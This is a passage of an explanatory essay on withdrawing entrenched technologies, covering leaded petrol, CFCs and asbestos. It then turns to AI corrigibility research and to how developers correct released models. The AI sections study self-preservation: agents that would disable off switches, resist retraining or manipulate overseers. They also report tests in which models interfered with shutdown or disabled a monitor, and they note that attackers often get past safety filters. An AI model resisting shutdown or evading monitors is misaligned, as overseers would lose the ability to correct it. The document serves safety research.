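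Patterson had shown that people were absorbing far more lead than was natural, but not that it hurt them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of milk teeth from children near Boston who had no symptoms of lead poisoning. The children with the most lead in their teeth scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after adjustment for family differences. A single study of this kind can't rule out every other difference between the children, but in 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies. They found no safe threshold, and the damage per microgram was greatest at levels that Kehoe had considered harmless. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a rise from 10 to 20 with a further loss of 1.9.

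### How the United States removed lead

American regulators began to restrict lead before Needleman published, partly because it ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers used the converters to meet the strict limits that the Clean Air Act of 1970 set on other exhaust gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore ordered larger petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel from 1974, and most new cars needed it from the 1975 model year. The number of cars that could use leaded petrol then fell as owners scrapped their old ones. Some drivers put leaded fuel in the new cars anyway, because it was cheaper.

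The EPA also issued a rule in 1973 to reduce lead in petrol on health grounds. Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule five to four, deciding that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. The court thus rejected the standard that Kehoe had defended for decades, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

Refineries could replace the lead by processing their petrol further, but this cost some much more than others. In 1982 the EPA let them trade rights to use lead. At a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, a refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol could use 110 million grams of lead. If it used only 80 million, it could sell the right to the other 30 million to a refinery with older equipment. The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986, and let refineries save unused rights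 until the end of 1987. Trading gave the slower refineries time to invest without permitting more lead in total. Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

The average American's blood lead fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, as refineries cut their use of lead by about half. For children aged one to five, the average fell from about 15 in the late 1970s to 0.8 in the 2010s. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and house paint, so petrol does not account for all of this longer decline. The fall between 1976 and 1980 is better evidence of petrol's effect because it closely followed petrol sales.

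### The last country, and the aeroplanes

When UNEP began a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, 117 countries still used it. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped in 2006, and Algeria, the last country using it, stopped in July 2021. The additive's makers had little reason to help. In 2010 Innospec, the last large manufacturer, admitted in a British court to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying the additive.

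UNEP estimates that the worldwide ban prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021). This figure must come from a model, because prevented deaths cannot be counted directly.

Small piston-engined aeroplanes still use leaded fuel, which is now the largest source of lead in American air, as Ryan noted in *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its final plan to replace the fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* points out that the national changeover has no firm start date or detailed schedule.

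The FAA is still testing three unleaded fuels, and none of their makers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. Each aeroplane will need at least a new placard, revised instructions and a logbook entry, and some will need new engine parts. Ryan's *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive and said there would be no arbitrary date without a safe replacement. The FAA (2026) requires airports that receive its grants to keep selling leaded fuel so that no pilot is left without it.

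### CFCs before the ozone hole

Early refrigerators used poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found that these could be replaced with CFCs, which are neither toxic nor flammable. By 1974 the world was producing about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and aerosol cans were the largest use.

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. James Lovelock, who first measured CFC-11 over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard. A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained why stability was the problem. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

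Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes out of the process unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, includes this discovery among the newly identified mechanisms of harm that societies find hardest to control. Scientists could not agree on how much ozone would be lost. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

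The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Many consumers had already switched, and manufacturers could use cheaper hydrocarbon propellants. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and for two years nobody could show what caused it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later, scientists announced that measurements from aircraft flown into the hole showed ozone disappearing where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was abundant. The treaty came slightly before the decisive evidence, whereas leaded petrol remained on sale in the United States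 for 17 years after Needleman's study.

### What the Montreal Protocol did

The first schedule was modest, but the parties soon tightened it.

| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, then a cut of half by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties review the science at least every four years and can vote to tighten the limits on listed substances without waiting for each government to ratify a new agreement. This arrangement resembles Parson's proposal for early controls that authorities can adjust as they learn.

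The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not buy refrigerators or air conditioners containing CFCs from them. Each country that joined shrank the market left to outsiders, which made joining more attractive to the next. Increasing returns of the kind in Arthur's model, which usually protect an established technology, therefore helped to remove CFCs.

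Poorer countries had produced little of the pollution and objected to paying for new equipment. In 1990 the richer members agreed to a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, an executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects. Every country eventually ratified the protocol.

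The replacements for CFCs had faults too. The first, HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less. The next, HFCs, did not, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which 164 of them had ratified by September 2025. WMO expects the resulting phase-down to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Because the treaty had its own scientific review and funding, the parties could use it to address the replacements' faults without negotiating a new one.

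### An illegal source of CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. By then, investigators from a campaign group had found Chinese foam factories using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

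China increased its inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their pre-2012 level. The violation was publicly discovered after about six years, and most of it ended little more than a year later. Discovery depended on having instruments that no factory owner controlled and that were close enough to identify the source. Many parts of the world have no station that close.

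Ozone monitoring may now get worse. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the monitoring network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that exemption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by seven years, to about 2073.

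### What remains after sales end

Ending the supply of a product does not remove what people have already released or installed. Lead from exhausts does not decay, so it stays in soil beside old roads, and wind and traffic stir it up again. In 2021 Eléonore Resongles and colleagues reported that up to 40 per cent of the lead in London's airborne dust still came from leaded petrol, about twenty years after Britain stopped selling it. Lead also stays in people's bones for decades. It is feasible to clean up one garden, but nobody has a practical way to clean a whole city's soil.

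CFCs remain in old refrigerators and in the foam insulation of buildings, from which they slowly leak. A recycling plant can recover the gas from a refrigerator, but stripping foam out of walls costs far more, and the protocol does not require it. Once the gas is in the atmosphere, people can only wait. The share left after *t* years is

share left = e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the average lifetime, about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Even if all leaks stopped today, 38 per cent of the CFC-11 and 61 per cent of the CFC-12 would still be there in fifty years.

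This is why recovery takes so long. The last completed assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their present policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

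The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but a strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade. A NASA scientist says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole could have been one or two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000.

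### Why one took so much longer

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1924–25 | 1974 |
| First lasting restriction in the United States | 1973–74 | 1978 |
| End of ordinary sales in the United States | 1996 | 1996 |
| End of ordinary sales worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |
| Years from warning to worldwide end | about 96 | 36 |
| Substitute | Known from the start, but dearer | Ready for aerosols, not for refrigerators |
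| Producers | A few additive makers, many refineries | A few chemical companies |
| Monitoring | Mostly by industry until the 1960s | By independent scientists from the start |
| Who paid | Mainly refiners and drivers in each country | Producers and users, with help for poorer countries |

The number of producers explains little of the difference, because only a few companies made each product. DuPont was a leading maker of both. A regulator has fewer firms to monitor when there are few producers, but those producers can also organise opposition easily.

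Most of the extra delay for lead came before the first restriction. American authorities took almost fifty years to begin restricting leaded petrol and another 22 or 23 to finish withdrawing it. With CFCs, they took four years to begin and another 18 to finish. In Collingridge's terms, the large difference was in the time taken to discover the mistake, and Kehoe's control of the research is a good explanation for much of it. It can't explain why many poorer countries used leaded petrol for decades after the evidence was clear. For lead, those countries had no treaty with deadlines and no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund, and old refineries were expensive to convert.

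Leaded petrol and CFCs were easier to withdraw than it might seem, partly because hardly anyone had to give up driving or refrigeration.

### Whether substitutes made withdrawal possible

A common explanation is that governments could ban these products because industry had replacements for them. The aerosol bans fit this explanation well. So does the case of leaded aviation fuel, which regulators have held back from banning because no replacement suits every engine.

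Having a substitute was not enough to end the use of leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley's team, which developed it, knew in the early 1920s that alcohol also prevented engine knock, and one American company sold unleaded petrol throughout the leaded era. But because lead was cheaper and the damage fell largely on other people, most drivers used leaded petrol for fifty years, until regulation forced a change.

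The history of CFCs supports the argument that regulation creates substitutes. DuPont looked for alternatives in the 1970s, cut back the work around 1980 when further rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as treaty negotiations advanced. The replacements cost several times as much, so no company could expect to sell them while CFCs remained legal. Once the Montreal Protocol set deadlines for reducing CFCs, electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without them, and some firms saved money as a result.

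Chemists already had promising substitutes for CFCs in 1987, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved to a complete ban only as these proved workable. They also exempted asthma inhalers for years because patients could not safely go without them. A deadline seems to work when engineers can see roughly how to meet it but otherwise have no commercial reason to try. The FAA now has a deadline for replacing leaded aviation fuel, but it is not yet clear whether the candidate fuels will work in every aeroplane.

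### Asbestos

Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because countries withdrew them, so they are a biased sample of entrenched technologies. The features they share may also be common among technologies that nobody managed to withdraw.

Asbestos has several of the same features. Most of the supply comes from a few countries, manufacturers have substitutes for nearly every use, and British inspectors documented lung disease among asbestos workers in 1930. More than 70 countries now ban it, but mines, mainly in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil, still produce over a million tonnes a year, much of it for cheap roofing in Asia. The EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency banned the last kind still used in the United States only in 2024.

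Exporting countries have also repeatedly blocked the listing of the main commercial form of asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. A listing would only require exporters to get the importing country's informed consent, but every member has to agree to it. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits if members cannot reach consensus.

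Countries that ban asbestos still have millions of buildings that contain it. Removing it can release the fibres, so owners often seal it and leave it in place.

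## Corrigibility as a property of an AI agent

Reactors, leaded petrol and asbestos are hard to remove because people depend on them or profit from them. Unlike these technologies, an AI agent might act to prevent its own removal, unless it is corrigible in the sense AI researchers use.

### Why an agent might resist

An AI agent could resist being switched off even if its developer did not build in any resistance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to disable its off switch first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) attributes this incentive to how rational agents choose, not to a survival instinct. Such an agent picks the action with the best expected result, measured in utility.

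Giving an agent a new goal interferes with its current one, just as shutdown does. A machine that fetches coffee will fetch less of it if programmers retrain it to make tea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) therefore treats shutdown as one kind of goal change. Programmers may need to change an agent's goal because they specified the wrong one, the agent learned a different one, or they have changed their minds. In each case, the agent would judge the correction by the goal that the programmers want to replace.

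Words such as "prefer" and "reason" here describe how an agent chooses between actions. They do not imply that it has feelings about them.

### The conditions set out in 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual incentives to resist. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their conditions, a corrigible agent must:

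1. tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The second condition matters because an agent could obey every order and still talk its programmers out of giving one. The fourth covers successors. If an agent writes a new version of itself or hands work to other agents, these successors must be corrigible too. Otherwise, the programmers could turn off the original while its replacement kept running.

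Soares and his colleagues then studied a simpler case, an agent with a single shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any agents it creates should behave the same way. The original agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal. The rule against causing a press excludes simply rewarding the agent for shutting down, because it might then do something alarming to get the programmers to press the button.

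Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI admitted in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2014), that nobody had shown that any proposal met all the conditions, even in this simple case.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) suggested making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. In his example, people who are unsure of an AI's motives station someone in a room with a finger on the detonator for explosives that would destroy it. A very intelligent AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it didn't care whether it was destroyed.

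Utility indifference is an attempt to achieve this by compensating the agent for being shut down. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 2 if someone shuts it down. Its designers add a bonus of 8 for shutdown, so that it expects 10 either way. The bonus has to be exact, because the agent would still gain by preventing shutdown if the bonus were 7, and by provoking it if the bonus were 9. The designers also have to adjust the bonus whenever these expected utilities change.

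The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* sets three requirements: the agent should want to preserve the button, should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. Compensation helps with the last two but not with the first. If the button's wire breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent expects 10 without the repair and 9.9 with it, so it leaves the wire broken. It also has no reason to build a successor with the button if one without it would take slightly fewer resources.

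The same problem affects any equipment that matters only during shutdown. A delivery drone that was indifferent in this way would have no reason to carry a parachute needed only if its operators shut it down in flight. It would also have no reason to make sure that the operators were well informed when they decided whether to shut it down.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues took a different approach and gave the agent an incentive to seek human judgement. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know whether it would help or harm a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

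Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad:

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should defer, because the human's veto removes the bad outcome. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

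0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 12 = 6 − 10.8*e*

This is more than 1.2 as long as *e* is below about 0.44. The robot should therefore defer even to a rather poor judge, but only because it is so unsure of its own judgement. As it becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring pays |
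|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

The robot acts on its confidence whether or not that confidence is justified. A robot that has wrongly become 99 per cent sure of what people want will ignore all but the most reliable human, though this is when it most needs correction. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because it gives the robot a strong incentive to keep asking, which makes it too inefficient to be useful. Asking may also take time. If each request reduced the payoff by 1 unit in the example, the 60 per cent robot would defer only while the error rate was below about 35 per cent.

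The human and the robot may also know different things. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Andrew Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information can make the robot less inclined to wait, because she can infer something from its decision to wait.

Hudson's more basic objection is that the robot in the game is already trying to do what is best for the human and is unsure only about what that is. Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI agent that aim, and an agent with some other goal would gain nothing from the human's advice about her own interests.

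### Thornley's three theorems

Developers who can't be sure of giving an agent the right goal might still hope to give it a goal that keeps it from interfering with its shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. If the agent prefers that nobody press the button, it will try to prevent the pressing, and if it prefers that someone press it, it will try to cause the pressing. For example, suppose the agent values running at 10 and shutdown at 0. It expects a 50 per cent chance of shutdown if it leaves the button alone and a 10 per cent chance if it interferes. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 5 and interfering has an expected value of 9, so the agent interferes.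 The theorem assumes that interfering uses up no resources and that the agent does not mind interfering for its own sake.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that may run for a short or a long time and discover between 0 and 5 facts. For any given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between discovering 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one. Since it prefers 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a long run, it must also prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short outcome and at most one long outcome. There are 36 possible pairs of a short and a long outcome, and it can be indifferent about at most 6 of them. In the other pairs, of which there are at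 least 30, it will have a preference about how long it runs.

The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts today in order to discover 101 tomorrow. Then it would also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering those 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. Developers could train an impatient agent, but it would be less useful.

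Thornley doubts that the obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that its trainers had thought of, because no simple rule defines every kind. Or it might learn a general aversion that was too weak to stop it from interfering when it had an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Nobody understands the inside of AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

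The theorems apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, so they do not prove that every useful agent will resist shutdown, and a designer can look for a condition to break. Thornley found no condition that, if broken, would clearly leave an agent both useful and safe. He has since focused on completeness, which requires an agent either to rank any two outcomes or to be exactly indifferent between them. He proposes training an agent to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a run of either length, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and so no reason to give anything up for more time.

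### A reply to the theorems

Thorstad disputes what the theorems show about existential catastrophe, by which he means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. People who worry about such a catastrophe often hear that someone could simply switch off a malfunctioning AI, and they answer that the AI would resist. Thorstad argues that they haven't supported this answer well enough.

One argument starts from the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. But an agent may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes, and survival might help with one and conflict with another. Whether the agent has reason to survive overall therefore depends on which goals it has and how it weighs them. Human extinction would also prevent an agent from achieving many goals, such as fetching people coffee.

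Thorstad replies to Thornley by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers after a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. Once someone asks, the agent has new evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will also not be indifferent to defying them. Thornley argues that it will be hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that his dog does not always do what he wants either, and still will not eat him. He thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is a long way from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

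Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about how agents behave in situations they did not encounter in training. Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a suitable new situation, far more of these goals favour continuing than shutdown. Thorstad replies that modern AI systems generalise from what they have learned, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

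In tests, some recent AI models have interfered with their own shutdown. Some researchers see this as an early sign that capable agents will be hard to correct. Thorstad thinks unclear instructions may explain much of the interference, and that it is weak evidence about how a model would behave in a catastrophe.

He is right that the theorems alone do not show that an agent would ignore a warning. But his reply relies on the same kind of assumption as the off-switch game, because a request will influence an agent only if it cares about what people want and trusts their judgement. In the earlier example, a robot that was 99 per cent confident deferred only to a human who was wrong less than 1.2 per cent of the time. The reply also works best when the stakes are highest, but most corrections concern smaller faults, where a request to stop gives the agent less reason to think that continuing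 would be a disaster.

Thorstad also warns of a "safety tax", which is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested Thornley's proposal in 2026 by training agents in simple simulated grids. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses each half the time will average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent will extend the run and collect 100. The loss may matter less where people, not the agent, decide how long it runs. Hudson adds that Thornley's proposal does not guarantee corrigibility, because the agent would treat even a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as certain.

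### Three recent designs

Nayebi's solution is to stop combining everything an agent should care about into one score. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deferring to people;
2. preserving their access to the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

He gives the higher scores so much weight that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on them. If the task score always lies between −10 and 10, an agent can gain at most 20 on the task by acting without approval. The penalty for doing so must therefore exceed 20 plus whatever the agent could gain on the other safety scores.

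The main assumption is that developers can measure all five things accurately. Nayebi proves that small errors lead to only a small chance of failure in a single decision. His guarantee for longer tasks is much more restrictive, because it requires each safety margin to exceed a bound on what the agent could gain later, and the margins and the bound depend on the same weights. These conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. This brings back Thornley's trade-off, because such an impatient agent would be little use for long tasks. The proofs also have the agent wait for human approval before every action, which would give its overseers a great deal of work.

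Nayebi shows that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has altered, will ever break the rules. But checking whether the agent will break them within a limited number of steps is feasible.

Hudson starts from an ordinary goal and converts it into a corrigible one. In one example, an agent has to cross a simulated grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a tile that may send it a request to shut down, and it can first make a detour to a button that blocks these requests. Hudson's method has three steps:

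1. Let the agent refuse any request at no cost, so that a detour to block requests is a waste of time.
2. Reward each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all requests, even when it accepts them.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting.

With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the agent's choices look like this:

| | Value under the original goal | Reward after the conversion |
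|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block requests first, refuse any that arrive | 9 | 9 |
| Block requests first, accept any that arrive | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent's best choice is now to go straight to the target and accept a request to shut down. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and the new goal gives no weight to later rewards, so the agent gains nothing from protecting its future self. It can still plan well because the reward for each action includes a prediction of that action's long-term results.

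This design assumes that training gives the agent the converted goal and that the agent's predictions are sound. Hudson expects the method to encourage corrigible behaviour even in an agent that does not neatly pursue a goal. But the method does not discourage an agent from blocking requests when doing so has no downside for the agent, so developers must make sure that interference always has one. To make the agent's successors corrigible as well, developers would have to know in advance which actions create incorrigible successors, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

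In Hudson's grid experiment, the converted goal usually produced the intended behaviour and the standard methods almost never did. Hudson also described the converted goal in the instructions given to three language models, and the rate at which they disabled a monitor fell from 73 to 1 per cent. This is encouraging evidence about instructions, but Hudson has not yet tested whether a language model trained on the converted goal would learn it more reliably.

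Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent runs inside two barriers, a weak inner one and a very strong outer one, with a shutdown button between them. An agent with modest abilities cannot reach the button and does the useful work instead, but one with dangerous abilities can get through the inner barrier, so it presses the button and shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) proposed a similar tripwire in *Shutdown-seeking AI*.

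Such an agent deliberately breaks the 2015 rule against seeking shutdown, and it might manipulate people into turning it off. Goldstein and Robinson consider this risk less serious than it sounds. Thorstad also drops the rule from his version of the problem, because he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

Conitzer lists the conditions the valve needs to work. The designers must foresee every dangerous ability and make it easier for a system to pass the inner barrier than to cause the danger. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can reach the button before they build one that can do serious harm. That system must press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer admits these are strong assumptions. The last may be the hardest to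 satisfy, since a company whose product kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the barrier and try again. He also worries that people might come to depend on a system that later reached the button.

### Whoever holds the controls

All these designs make an agent easier to control, even for someone careless or malicious. Thornley sets this problem aside by assuming that all humans want the same things, which he acknowledges is false. Hudson concedes that a corrigible agent would let its controllers replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves their private interests.

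Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since an agent can obey every correction and still do harm on balance, or resist correction and do good on balance. As a partial remedy, he describes an agent that will do no harm on average if its overseer switches it off whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping, and if stopping is itself harmless on average. But the overseer in his model is a single human whose interests define what counts as a benefit, so if she were a fraudster, a profitable fraud would satisfy these conditions.

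Even a well-meaning overseer may not be vigilant enough. Conitzer points out that people may find it hard to judge whether an AI is dangerous, and may keep it running because they enjoy the benefits.

Hudson would use company commitments, regulation or oversight bodies to restrict who may change an agent and what changes they may make. An agent can be corrigible towards the people who use an approved channel without obeying everyone who tries to alter it. This does not solve the problem if the approved controllers abuse their power.

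Another answer is to let the agent reject corrections that it judges harmful. That would be safer only if its judgement were better than its controllers'. If it were not, they would have no way to correct it. A less risky compromise is an agent that may refuse harmful tasks but never resists shutdown or retraining. A malicious controller could still retrain it until it stopped refusing.

Control over retraining is more dangerous in the wrong hands than control over shutdown. Someone who controls an agent's off switch can deprive people of a useful service, which may be serious in a hospital, but someone who can retrain the agent can give it a new purpose. Developers could therefore reasonably let more people stop an agent than change its goals.

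## What a developer can still change after releasing an AI model

A developer may be unable to correct an AI model after release, even if the model never resists correction. What the developer can still change depends mainly on where the model runs and who holds its weights.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what a developer can do when a model already in use proves dangerous, drawing heavily on a paper by Shevlane and colleagues from the same year. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features or abilities, forbid particular uses, or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues took from cybersecurity the distinction between containment, which stops an incident from spreading, and remediation, which fixes its cause. If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, closing their account contains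 the incident, while changing the model so that it cannot help the next person fixes the cause. O'Brien and colleagues warned that developers would be unable to enforce most of these measures on models that anyone can download.

The list is now three years old. More recently, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models, and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the users have limited skill. The ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

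| Form of release | Modify | Constrain | Withdraw | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat service | For everyone, often within days | Any user or use the developer can detect | Within hours | Past answers and what people did with them |
| Hosted model in other firms' products | As above, but changes may break the products | Customers directly, their users only indirectly | Within hours, if customers have a fallback | Changed routines and records |
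| Model on users' devices | When a device accepts an update | Mostly through updates | When a device accepts an update | Copies on devices that never update |
| Open-weight model | Only in new versions | Mainly through licence terms | Only from sites that agree to remove it | All existing copies and altered versions |
| Agent with credentials and memory | Depends on where its model runs | Its tools and permissions, some of which other firms control | The model may stop before its activities do | Messages, purchases, running programs and stored notes |

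### Correcting a hosted chat service

A company that runs its own chat service can correct the model for all its users at once. The quickest methods don't change the model's weights. The company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. It can add a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. It can also send some requests to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters to divert requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

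A filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model, so the correction fails whenever someone gets past the filter. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts.

The developer can also go back to an earlier version of the model. This is fast if the developer has kept a copy, but it doesn't help if that version has the same fault. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples, can address older faults. It takes longer because the developer has to check that the repair works and hasn't caused new problems. O'Brien and colleagues add that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

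The most thorough remedy is to remove the harmful material from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Few faults would justify this, because one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how quickly a developer can correct a hosted model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

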